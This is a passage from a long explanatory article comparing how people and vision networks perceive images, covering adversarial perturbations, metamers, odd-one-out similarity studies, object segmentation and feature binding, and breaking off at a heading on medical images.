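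A picture that people can't recognise as a cat may therefore still contain real evidence for "cat". This is compatible with other networks failing to recognise ResNet-50's metamers. By training on thousands of such pictures, a network can learn a weak regularity that they share, even though a network given only one may respond mainly to its noise.

### Objections to the mislabelled-pictures experiment

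The altered pictures may have contained faint traces of cues that people use, known as robust features. For example, altering pictures towards "cat" could add a weak whisker-like edge to each one, which a new network might learn from. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy when the new labels were random. They are less likely to explain the results of the fixed-rule version, where each picture also contains a much clearer cue for the wrong answer.

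*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* raises the possibility that the new network copies the old one, since the old network's responses determined both the alterations and the labels. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new one can't be reproducing the old one's weights. It could still be acquiring the old one's features, as they had claimed. Those features also have to be useful, or the new network would fail on ordinary photographs.

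Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed a different kind of adversarial example. These mislead one network but not others, and a new network can't learn to classify ordinary photographs from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. Their experiment shows only that some small changes carry useful information. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes this distinction explicit and uses the name "adversarial bugs" for changes that exploit only the blind spots of one set of weights.

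Researchers also disagree about what the useful features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that they are mostly small patterns closely connected to larger ones that people can interpret, rather than separate statistical accidents in the photographs. On this view, a network might detect a cat's ear partly by the fine pattern along its edge, and a tiny change to that pattern would disrupt the detection. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features are broadly useful. It proposes the stricter test of whether a network can learn good general representations from non-robust features alone.

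### What people see in misleading pictures

If these patterns predict what is in a photograph, human vision might also have learned to use them. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments on pictures that networks misclassify. Some were the odd patterns mentioned earlier, and the others were photographs, handwritten digits or computer-generated objects with misleading alterations. In most of the experiments, people had to guess which label a machine had given each picture.

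Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated how often people agreed with it on average. The two measures give very different impressions, as these results from seven of the experiments show (all figures in per cent):

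| Pictures and choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 98 | 74.2 | 50 |
| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 91 | 61.6 | 50 |
| Patterns: 48 labels | 88 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Coloured static: eight pictures for one label | 81 | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| Altered digits: nine other digits | 89 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Photographs with an altered corner: two labels | 87 | 73.5 | 50 |
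| Altered 3D objects: two labels | 83 | 59.6 | 50 |

With 48 labels and 48 pictures, a person counted as agreeing with the machine if they chose its label for as few as two pictures. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that blindfolded people would have reached about 45% on the first measure because of how it treated borderline scores. None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels, in this experiment or a variant of it, agreed with the machine on more than half of the pictures.

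Dujmović and colleagues think that people made educated guesses from simple features such as colour. For example, a network had labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano". People can easily choose "volcano" if the alternatives are unrelated to the picture, but lighters, missiles and table lamps can also produce an orange glow. When the experimenters used such competing labels for ten of the patterns, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time. The experimenters chose the competing labels by their own judgement, which made agreement harder, just as random labels make it easier. But the network had chosen "volcano" from 1,000 labels with over 99% confidence, while people could only narrow the possibilities to a few.

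Quirks of individual networks can't explain the whole difference. Dujmović and colleagues also selected 20 patterns to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. When people chose among competing labels, they picked the networks' label less often than they would have by choosing at random. Networks can therefore agree on a picture because of evidence that people don't use in the same way. All ten were convolutional networks, so other designs might have responded differently.

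Neither study tested the faint changes that first made adversarial examples famous. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could detect these changes, and suggested that the limits of human eyesight might be why.

### Small but measurable effects on people

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested changes much closer to these. In their first experiment, 38 people briefly saw altered pictures and chose between two labels, such as "dog" and "cat". When an alteration was meant to make networks label a dog "cat", people made more errors than when the same alteration was upside down, by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). But the alterations were large, up to 32 levels per pixel, and may have hidden parts of the dog.

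The later experiments used changes of 2 to 16 levels and had no time limit. People saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The photograph might show an omelette, so its visible content didn't help them choose.

Veerabadran and colleagues first compared a picture of a cat altered to be more catlike with the same picture altered to be less catlike, but people might simply have chosen the sharper picture. They then compared an alteration towards "cat" with the mirror image of that alteration. People might have chosen the more distorted picture in this comparison, but a control experiment found no evidence that they did.

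The best evidence comes from a version of the experiment with 389 people, in which one picture was altered towards one category, such as "cat", and the other towards another, such as "truck". In separate blocks of trials, people chose which picture looked more like each category. Their choices shifted with the question in the direction the networks predicted, whereas a simple preference for the sharper or more distorted picture would have led them to choose the same one each time. Across all sizes of alteration, people chose the predicted picture 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

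With changes of only two levels, people chose the predicted picture on 52% of trials. A network that had played no part in creating the alterations did so on 85.3%. These figures are easier to compare if each observer either detects the relevant signal or guesses:

share correct = s + (1 − s) / 2

where s is the share of trials on which the observer detects the signal. People's 52% gives an s of 4%, and the network's 85.3% gives 71%. People probably don't alternate between perfect detection and guessing, but the calculation shows how large the difference is.

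Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. The alterations may instead have contained faint traces of ordinary visible features, as Goh found in the mislabelled pictures. This would fit the Veerabadran team's finding that people chose alterations made with transformers more often than those made with convolutional networks, since the transformers' alterations contained more edges. But the correlation between edge strength and people's choices was only 0.16, so visible edges alone explain little of the pattern.

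### Newer networks

Larger collections of training pictures and newer designs have made networks more resistant to some kinds of distortion, but haven't necessarily made their metamers easier for people to recognise. Across 26 vision networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how recognisable a network's metamers were and how well it did on two standard tests of resistance to distorted or unusual pictures (−0.16 and −0.17). Resistance to adversarial changes didn't reliably predict recognisability either. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted these changes about equally well, but people recognised one version's metamers considerably more often.

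This is because the two tests measure different things. A network resists an adversarial change if it gives the same answer to two pictures that look the same to people. Its metamers, which are pictures it treats as the same, are recognisable if people also give them the same answer. A network could therefore resist every adversarial change and still have unrecognisable metamers, for example if it treats a patch of noise the same as a cat.

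*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) repeated the metamer procedure with more networks, including a vision transformer. Metamers from the late layers of single networks were still unrecognisable, but pictures made to match several networks at once were easier to recognise. The program switched between networks every few steps, so the final picture had to match all of them. This supports the explanation based on individual quirks, because a pattern that relies on one network's quirks is unlikely to work for the others.

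The comparison of 52% with 85.3% for people's sensitivity to faint changes used image classifiers that predate current vision-language models. A current model might resist these alterations better, but that alone would not make it more like people. People in this experiment slightly preferred the altered omelette when asked which one looked more like a cat, so a humanlike model would have to show the same slight preference.

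## Which of three objects does not belong

A person and a network can both name a car and an aeroplane correctly but differ on how similar the two are. Naming tests miss this difference because they score each picture separately. Psychologists can look for it by showing people three objects and asking which is the odd one out. The answer shows which two objects the person considers most alike. Given a cat, a goldfish and a carrot, a person might pick the carrot because the other two are animals, or the cat because the other two are orange.

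### From millions of choices to a few dozen dimensions

*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* describes THINGS, a database of 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. The largest experiment of this type used one photograph from THINGS for each kind of object, and 12,340 people made 4.7 million choices. The 1,854 objects can form about 1.06 billion sets of three. People judged only about 0.44% of these, so predicting the rest requires a model of how people choose.

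Martin Hebart and colleagues published such a model in 2020. It gives each object a list of numbers, none of them below zero, and each number measures how strongly one property applies to the object. To calculate the similarity s of two objects, the model multiplies their two numbers for each property and adds up the results (the dot product). The chance that a person judges objects i and j to be the most similar pair, which makes k the odd one out, is

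P(i and j) = e^s(i,j) / [e^s(i,j) + e^s(i,k) + e^s(j,k)]

Suppose there are only two properties, "animal" and "orange". The cat has the numbers (2, 0), the goldfish (1, 1) and the carrot (0, 1). The similarity of the cat and the goldfish is 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2. The table gives all three pairs, first with these numbers and then for an observer who counts "orange" three times as heavily. Percentages are rounded.

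| Most similar pair | Odd one out | Similarity | Chance | Similarity, orange × 3 | Chance, orange × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and goldfish | Carrot | 2 | 67% | 2 | 26% |
| Goldfish and carrot | Cat | 1 | 24% | 3 | 71% |
| Cat and carrot | Goldfish | 0 | 9% | 0 | 4% |

The most likely odd one out is the carrot for one observer and the cat for the other, although both detect the same properties. Giving the properties different weights is therefore enough to make two observers disagree about which objects belong together.

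A program learns the properties from the recorded choices, so nobody chooses them in advance. It starts with random numbers for every object. For each recorded choice, it calculates how probable that choice is under the current numbers, then adjusts the three objects' numbers to make it more probable. It also applies a penalty that pushes most numbers to zero, so dimensions that don't help predict choices disappear. Since no number can be negative, one dimension can't cancel out another, which makes it easier to interpret each as a property. Researchers then name each dimension by looking at the photographs with the highest numbers on it. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* lists "red", "round" and "animal-related" among the dimensions learned from human choices.

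A few dozen dimensions predict people's choices almost as well as possible. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66 dimensions correctly predicted 64.1% of human choices not used for fitting. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the practical limit is about 66.7% because people often disagree about the same three objects.

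These dimensions depend on the pictures people compare, so they are not a complete list of what people perceive. *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports 36 dimensions, based on 1.8 million judgements of 600 photographs of materials. Many of them, such as "repetitive", describe surfaces. Surfaces matter more when every photograph shows a material, because none can stand out by showing, say, an animal.

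### Treating a network as a participant

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, repeated the analysis with VGG-16, one of the networks in the original experiment on shape and texture. VGG-16 only produces labels, so the researchers inferred its choices from its internal activity. For 24,102 photographs, 13 of each THINGS object, they recorded the activity in the last layer before the labels. For each set of three photographs, they calculated the dot product of each pair's activity, took the pair with the highest value as the most similar, and counted the remaining photograph as the network's odd one out. They did this for 20 million sets and then fitted dimensions to the choices, as they did for people.

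There were 70 dimensions for VGG-16 and 68 for people. Two experts rated each dimension as mainly visual, mainly semantic, a mixture of the two, or unclear. Visual dimensions included "round", "green" and "stringy". Semantic ones concerned what an object is or what people know about it, such as whether it is food or belongs in a home. The experts rated only five of the human dimensions and six of VGG-16's as unclear. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated for people, who had few mixed ones, while visual and mixed dimensions dominated for VGG-16.

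Four other networks showed the same visual bias. Mahner and colleagues found a similar pattern when they analysed the dimensions' descriptions with a language-processing method, so the raters' expectations probably don't explain the bias.

Visual bias is broader than texture bias because visual features include shape. VGG-16 had dimensions for round, boxy and tube-shaped objects, even though it usually relied on texture rather than shape when the two conflicted.

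Many of the network's dimensions looked much like human ones, so Mahner and colleagues checked whether the dimensions represented the properties they were named after. They made heat maps of the parts of a photograph that most affected a dimension, used an image generator to produce pictures that scored as high as possible on it, and measured the effect of changing an object's colour, shape or background. All three checks largely supported the names.

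A direct comparison of the AI's dimensions with the human ones showed differences. In the Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way*, Mahner gives the example of a dimension that seemed to represent animals but left out many pictures of animals and included many pictures of other things.

The checks could miss this because heat maps and generated pictures mostly show what makes a dimension respond strongly. Suppose a dimension responds to fur against a green background. Its highest-scoring photographs might all show cats, sheep and foxes, and a generator would produce more furry animals. Neither would show that a goldfish scores close to zero or that a fur hat on a lawn scores high. The same problem can affect the names researchers give to features inside any network.

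The comparison between people and networks is also less equal than the shared analysis suggests. People could decide what made an object different, while the network's choices came from a fixed calculation that used all the activity in one layer. VGG-16 had been trained to assign images to 1,000 labels, which did not require it to represent a car and an aeroplane as similar. Its activity might still contain the information needed for more humanlike choices, but with too little weight in the calculation.

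### Telling cars apart but missing what they share with aeroplanes

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that a network's agreement with human similarity judgements depended much more on its training data and training goals than on its size and architecture, which had almost no effect. Networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects, which often have little in common visually. A crown and a throne, for example, belong together because monarchs use both. Applying a linear transformation, which reweights and mixes the numbers in a representation, substantially improved agreement, even on judgements from other datasets.

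Lampinen and Greff (2025) of Google DeepMind point out in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that a system may identify hundreds of car makes and models but miss that a car and an aeroplane are both large vehicles made mostly of metal. In another of their examples, which uses photographs of a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on background colour and texture.

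*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) tested how common such disagreements are. In the study, 473 people picked the odd one out in three kinds of set: three broadly different things, three pictures from one category, or two pictures from one category and one from another. Five people judged each set. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a person agreed with the majority of the other four, and in which models agreed with the majority before and after the retraining described below.

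| Pictures in the set | People | Models before | Models after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 61.9 | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 |
| All from one category | 65.9 | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 |
| Two from one category, one from another | 89.2 | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 |

Models trained to label photographs were already close to the human level when two of the pictures came from the same category, which is the distinction they are trained to make. But when the pictures showed three broadly different things, one of these models, a vision transformer, scored 36.1%, barely better than guessing. It represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because the photographs had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

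### Using human judgements to reorganise a network

The human choices cover only 1,854 photographs. Lampinen and Greff explain that a large vision model trained directly on so few pictures quickly overfits and loses many of its earlier skills. The researchers therefore used the human choices to train one model, which then produced training data for the others.

1. They started with a large SigLIP model and left its weights unchanged. They trained only a transformation of its output, x′ = Wx + b. Here x is the model's list of 1,152 numbers for a picture, W is a grid of weights and b is a list of numbers to add. A penalty kept W close to a uniform scaling, so that pictures with similar representations would mostly stay similar. The training target was an estimate of how people would divide between the three possible answers, so the model also learned which sets people find ambiguous. Its agreement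 with human choices rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, with a practical limit of 66.7%.

2. This model, the teacher, then judged new pictures. The researchers used its representations to sort about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters. They drew ten million sets of three, usually with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each set, the teacher calculated how likely each pair was to be the most similar.

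3. They trained other models, the students, to produce the same probabilities. This time they adjusted all the weights, with a penalty for moving far from the original ones.

For one set of three pictures, the training in the last step minimises

loss = Σ p × ln(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair, q is the student's, and Σ means adding up the results for the three pairs. Suppose the teacher gives 0.8 to fox and cat, 0.1 to fox and starfish, and 0.1 to cat and starfish. A student that relies on the backgrounds might give 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, for a loss of 0.91. If training changes its probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.12. To get there, the student has to represent the fox as more like the cat and less like the starfish.

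After training, the student models represented lizards as closer to other animals and further from plants. Their agreement with people improved most on sets of three broadly different things, where every student scored higher than people did. The correct answer was the majority's choice, and a model trained to predict typical choices doesn't have the quirks that make one person differ from the majority. The higher scores therefore don't mean that the students understand human categories better than people do.

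The student models also became uncertain about more of the sets that people were uncertain about. On sets of three broadly different things, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose to between 0.48 and 0.51, from between −0.01 and 0.18.

The students also became more robust. When models had to learn each new category from a single labelled picture, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. One model, DINOv2, became 2.7 times as accurate on pictures of pets. All students did better when the training and test pictures came from different subgroups of a category, such as different breeds of dog. Their accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify.

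The human judgements may explain only part of this robustness. The teacher had learned from millions of pictures with text, while some of the students had learned only from ImageNet, so those students could have learned some of the teacher's other knowledge along with the human preferences.

The teacher's own improvement is clearer evidence about how people and models differ. A linear transformation can't add information about a picture that the representation lacks, so the 17-point rise in agreement must have come mostly from changing the emphasis on information already there, much like changing the weight of "orange" in the carrot example. This change was not simple, though, since W contains about 1.3 million weights.

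Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two older vision-language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both agreed with people about as often as the better vision models did before retraining, or slightly more often, but much less often than the student models did afterwards.

### Human categories without pictures

Du and colleagues gave the same 4.7 million sets of three objects to two commercial models. Gemini Pro Vision received photographs, while ChatGPT-3.5 received only each object's name and a short description. They fitted 66 dimensions to each model's choices and found that many were easy to interpret and closely matched human ones. They conclude that the models' representations have fundamental similarities to people's but are not identical.

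ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions predicted 56.7% of its own choices, Gemini's predicted 63.4% of its own, and people's predicted 64.1% of theirs. These figures measure how consistently a few dozen properties explain each observer's choices, whether or not those properties are humanlike, so they don't measure agreement with people. Xinhua (2025) reports a separate comparison of the choices themselves, which found that models trained on both pictures and text were more consistent with people.

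The obvious objection is that these models learned human categories from human writing. People constantly write that cats are animals and that cars and aeroplanes are vehicles, so a model that predicts text well has to learn many of these groupings. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) supports this objection, because it found that models trained only to predict text develop representations of concepts that predict human judgements well.

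The results for ChatGPT-3.5 support it too, because that model received no pictures. Its instructions also supplied some of the categories. In one example, the three objects are an alpaca, described as a domesticated llama; a suit of armour, described as a protective covering made of metal; and an antelope, described as a ruminant. A model can pick the armour from these descriptions without any visual ability.

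Du and colleagues also found that the models' dimensions matched activity in brain regions that respond to bodies, faces and places. But in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025) point to growing evidence that features from language models predict the brain's responses to both pictures and language. The match may therefore reflect what people know about the objects they are looking at, and does not show that the models represent what those objects look like.

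The similarity is real even if the objection holds. A model that learned from text that a whale is a mammal has still learned it, and many people learned it from words too. But the similarity can't show that a model picks out the same features in a picture as people do. We also can't tell from it whether different models converge on the same categories because those categories exist in the world or because all the models learned from people's descriptions of it.

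### Perception and knowledge

Odd-one-out choices reveal more about how people organise objects they have already recognised than about how they recognise them. In the experiment by Muttenthaler and colleagues, people had up to 15 seconds for each set and could not answer during the first second. This gave them enough time to recognise a fox, a starfish and a cat and to remember that two of them are mammals. The instructions also allowed them to use either the meaning of the objects or their appearance.

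Visual search depends less on such knowledge. In *Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks*, 16 people looked at arrays of objects and indicated as quickly as they could which side contained the odd one. People take longer to find an object when it looks more like the others to them. A lizard may be hard to spot among leaves, even though nobody would say it belongs with them. A network that represents lizards as close to plants may therefore match people's visual search better than it matches their considered choices. If so, its visual bias would partly be a difference in what people and the network know or emphasise, not only in what they perceive.

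The THINGS choices can't separate these explanations, because people saw only one photograph of each kind of object. If the apple was red, people could have grouped it with a fire engine because they saw its colour or because they know that apples are often red. If other people saw a green apple with the same two objects and chose differently, the colour in the photograph must have mattered, since what people know about apples would be the same.

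## Splitting a scene into separate objects

A mug with a printed logo stands on a book, and the book lies on a table. Someone who counts things with everyday names finds three objects. Someone who counts regions with clear borders finds more, because the logo, the handle and the mug's shadow have borders too. Someone could instead count whatever moves together when pushed. Pushing the mug moves only the mug, but pushing the book also moves the mug, and pushing the table moves everything. By this definition, what counts as one object depends on where someone pushes.

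An adult asked what is on the table would normally mention the mug and the book but not the logo or the shadow. Dividing the scene by name or by movement would produce the same list, so the answer doesn't show which criterion the adult used. The two criteria give different results for a wall or the sky, which people can name but not push. Rutar and colleagues describe three theories of how people identify objects: by grouping surfaces, by expecting things to behave in certain ways, and by recognising what they can do with them. In an experiment they cite by Tucker and Ellis, people pressed a left or right button to indicate whether a pictured object was upright. People responded faster when the object's handle was on the same side as the correct button, although the handle was irrelevant to the task. Adults, unlike young infants, use appearance as well as motion, so no single definition seems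 to be their default.

*Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025) explains that annotators usually make training data for segmentation models by searching each picture for anything that fits a category description, such as "car", and outlining it. In two widely used collections, COCO and ADE20K, the resulting outlines sometimes join things that can move separately, split one thing into parts, or mark shapeless areas such as sky.

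### Segmenting from a click

Segment Anything (SAM), a model from Meta, outlines a region around a point the user clicks, without needing a category. A small network combines the output of an image encoder with the position of the click and estimates whether each pixel belongs to the region. A user who clicks on the logo might want the logo or the whole mug, so the model can output several regions with a confidence score for each. To segment a whole picture, a program supplies a grid of clicks and removes duplicate regions.

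SAM learned from outlined regions that didn't have to move as a unit. Venkatesh and colleagues found that it often outlines logos on bottles, shadows, camera lenses, printed designs and areas of human skin. People can see these regions too, but treat a logo as part of a bottle and a lens as part of a camera. Segments based on the attention maps of DINO networks instead tended to merge neighbouring objects of the same category.

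### Objects as things that move together

Venkatesh and colleagues define a "Spelke segment", named after the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, as a group of pixels that move together when something pushes the object they show. To find such segments in still pictures, they trained SpelkeNet, a transformer with seven billion adjustable weights, on about 7,000 hours of video. It learned to predict the optical flow that might follow from a picture.

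The researchers then give the network a photograph, specify that the camera is still, and insert a small movement at one point, which they call a virtual poke. The network fills in how the rest of the scene would move. They repeat this with pokes in different directions and calculate a score for each position u in the picture:

score(u) = average of f · d(u)

Here f is the movement of the poke, d(u) is the predicted movement at u, and the dot is the dot product of their horizontal and vertical parts. Suppose the pokes move the mug's body by one unit to the right, left, up and down in turn. If the handle moves 0.9 units in the same direction each time, it scores 0.9. If the network predicts that a nearby spoon will move 0.5 units to the right each time, the four dot products are 0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0, so the spoon scores 0. A threshold then separates high scores from low ones.

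Several predictions are needed because a poke can have more than one plausible result. Pushing a person's hand might move only the hand or the whole person. An earlier method in *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023) also simulated motion, but its network gave only one prediction, which blurred such alternatives together. The paper also suggested treating objecthood as a matter of degree, based on how often two parts of a scene would move together. This fits the mug and the book, which move together only after some pushes. When Venkatesh and colleagues poked the bottom of a stack, SpelkeNet's segment included everything the poked object supported.

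The researchers tested the method on 500 selected pictures with outlined objects, after removing the outlines of backgrounds and of things that normally stay put, such as kitchen sinks and traffic signs. The table compares SpelkeNet with SAM2, the second version of SAM, and ProMerge, a method that groups parts of a picture without human labels. Precision is the share of a model's regions that match an outlined object, and recall is the share of outlined objects that the model finds. Both are averaged over increasingly strict requirements for a match.

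| Model | Overlap, one click per object | Overlap, no clicks | Precision, no clicks | Recall, no clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpelkeNet | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| SAM2 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| ProMerge | – | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

SpelkeNet did better with clicks, but SAM2 had higher overlap and recall without them. In the test without clicks, a program matched each outlined object with one of the model's many regions. SAM2 had therefore often outlined the movable object, along with many other regions. Its precision was low partly because the test counts a good outline of a wall or a sink as a mistake. SAM2 thus differs from the Spelke definition more in which regions it selects than in whether it can find the right ones.

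The choice of region affects how accurately programs can edit photographs. Venkatesh and colleagues used both models' segments in four programs that move objects within photographs, and SpelkeNet's gave more accurate results in all four. In one program, the moved object's overlap with its correct position rose from 0.63 to 0.78. But they didn't ask people to segment the 500 test pictures independently, so the scores measure agreement with a definition drawn from research on infants, not directly with human perception.

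A click also helps the model somewhat by revealing that there is an object at that point. Rutar and colleagues object to tests in which the experimenter does the hard part by supplying what the system should have produced with another ability. They conclude that current benchmarks can detect separate abilities, such as segmenting an object or recognising what it is good for, but not a failure to combine them. One program might outline a mug correctly, another might predict that an unsupported mug falls, and a third might find a handle to grip. These results wouldn't show that a single system can find a mug without help, outline it, and use the outline to predict the fall and plan the grip.

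### Which colour belongs to which shape

A system also has to keep track of which features belong to which object. If a picture contains a red square and a green circle, a list of its features might be "red, green, square, circle". A picture of a green square and a red circle would produce the same list. The difficulty of keeping "red" with "square" and "green" with "circle" is called the binding problem.

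One solution is a separate code for every combination of colour and shape, but ten colours and ten shapes would then need 100 codes instead of 20. Separate codes also make it harder for a system to apply what it learns about red squares to red circles. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, argue that people and vision-language models both reuse the same codes for different objects, which helps them generalise but lets objects interfere with each other. People usually avoid interference by attending to one object at a time. When they have to answer quickly or their attention is overloaded, they sometimes report a red square when the picture contains only a green square and a red circle.

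Campbell and colleagues tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models always found a green circle among red circles, even with 50 objects in the picture. They had more trouble finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts, which requires combining colour and shape. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. This comparison alone doesn't prove that the models had trouble combining the two features, because the harder task also required them to tell two letters apart.

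In another experiment, Campbell and colleagues asked the models to describe pictures of 10 to 15 flat shapes and varied how many features the shapes shared. A model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, for example, could report a yellow X. The descriptions contained more errors when the pictures had more groups of shapes like these. Splitting pictures into separate images raised GPT-4v's accuracy at naming all the features in a set of visual puzzles from 85% to 100%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored 100% without the split.

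The models also counted reliably only up to about five objects, close to the four to six that people can reliably estimate at a glance. This resemblance is only approximate, because Campbell and colleagues took the human results from earlier experiments rather than showing people the same pictures. The models did worst when all the objects were identical. A picture of identical red circles has no second colour or shape to confuse with the first, so these errors suggest that the models had trouble keeping objects apart rather than assigning features to them.

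The leading systems of late 2026 seem to have no published scores on these tests. The newest evidence comes from much smaller open models. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* that Qwen2.5-VL-7B still directed attention to objects that shared a feature with the search target. They then trained two versions of the model to search among 50 coloured letters. One version answered immediately, while the other first wrote down the coordinates, shape and colour of each object.

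Both versions were almost perfect when the picture contained one target, as in training. Only the version that pointed to each object still did well when the picture contained several targets, which should make the task easier. That version also counted 11 to 15 objects after training on at most ten, while the other version's accuracy fell to 0%. The counting result is less informative, because a model never trained to answer "11" may fail to do so even if it detects every object.

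Pointing appears to work much like human attention. Haputhanthri and colleagues examined Molmo-7B, an open model trained to point, and found that its attention moved to each object as it wrote that object's coordinates. This attention helped control the answer. When they replaced the model's attention to one object with its attention to a later one, it skipped the objects in between, wrote the later object's coordinates and continued from there. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models distinguish objects using a kind of index based on location, and traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism.

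### Where the information is lost

Binding errors may start in the image encoder or in the language model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, tested image encoders on their own. They showed DINOv2 pictures of 18 coloured shapes and trained probes on its internal activity. A probe is a small classifier that tries to extract one kind of information from a network while the network's own weights stay fixed. Here the probes had to determine which of 64 combinations of colour and shape were present. The researchers measured success as

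share of information recovered = 1 − remaining uncertainty / original uncertainty

The original uncertainty was 39.9 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The probes reduced it to 3.1 bits using the activity for all the patches, so they recovered 92.2% of the information. They recovered 48.5% using only the network's summary of the whole picture.

Vision-language models usually receive the activity for all the patches, so their language models may often fail to use available information. But Campbell and colleagues tested models that don't use DINOv2 as their encoder, and coloured shapes that don't overlap are easier to separate than objects in most photographs. Huang and colleagues also note that a network may not use everything a probe can extract from it.

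### Whether two patches belong to the same object

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, used probes to test whether transformers represent which patches of a photograph belong to the same object. Their probe shortens the network's lists of numbers for two patches and takes the dot product of the short lists, except that it subtracts some of the products instead of adding them. It converts the sum s into a probability:

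chance of same object = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + b))

where b is a number learned in training. If s + b is 2, the chance is 88%, and if it is −2, the chance is 12%. A simpler probe that scored each patch separately and added the scores did worse. So did a probe that only compared the patches' likely categories, which suggests that the network represents more than "both patches show a car".

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" would be correct 72.6% of the time. The table shows how much the probe improved on that baseline for four large transformers.

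| Network | How it learned | Accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Matching altered views of unlabelled pictures | 90.2 | 17.6 |
| Supervised transformer | Labelled photographs | 84.2 | 11.6 |
| CLIP | Pictures with text | 82.9 | 10.3 |
| MAE | Reconstructing hidden patches | 76.3 | 3.7 |

The designs are similar, so the differences probably come mostly from training. MAE may be able to reconstruct many hidden patches from nearby colours and textures without representing where each object ends.

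In a picture with several red cars, DINOv2's middle layers distinguished the individual cars, but later layers increasingly represented them as one group. Grouping them may help the model name a category, but it makes the later layers less useful for counting objects.

To test whether DINOv2 uses the same-object information, Li and colleagues took the part of each patch's activity that the probe relied on and shuffled it among the patches. They then trained a new segmentation stage on the result. The overlap score for individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. When they instead averaged that part of the activity across each object's patches, using the correct outlines, the score rose to 37.0%. These results suggest the information is useful for segmentation, but shuffling could also have damaged other information in the same part of the activity. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they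 did not establish a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks.

The probe is also less accurate on large objects than its overall accuracy suggests. Singal (2026) repeated the test in a single-author preprint, *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*. The probe correctly linked patches of the same object 97.5% of the time for objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% of the time for objects of 64 or more. The main cause was the distance between patches. For patches of the same object in COCO photographs, the average probability the probe gave that they belonged together fell from 0.69 for close pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart.

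Some decline is expected, because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. But the probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same category than two of different categories. The gap was only about five or six points on a simple measure of similarity between the patches' representations, so similarity explains less than half of the effect. Singal did not test people on the same pairs, so it is unclear how much of this pattern is specific to networks.

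The probe linked a part to its whole, such as a handle to a mug, as readily as it linked two patches within the whole. This seems closer than SAM's separate regions to how people see a mug. But the probe learned from outlines of whole named objects in ADE20K, which favoured counting the handle as part of the mug. A probe trained on which things move together might divide the same activity differently, for example by linking the mug to the book beneath it.

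## Medical images in which a network finds what doctors cannot see

A person can check a network's label for an ordinary photograph by looking at the picture, even if the network used patterns people can't see. With medical images, sometimes even a specialist can't check the answer by looking. Networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, and a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors don't normally get this information from these images, so they can't easily tell what the networks are using.

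### Race from X-rays
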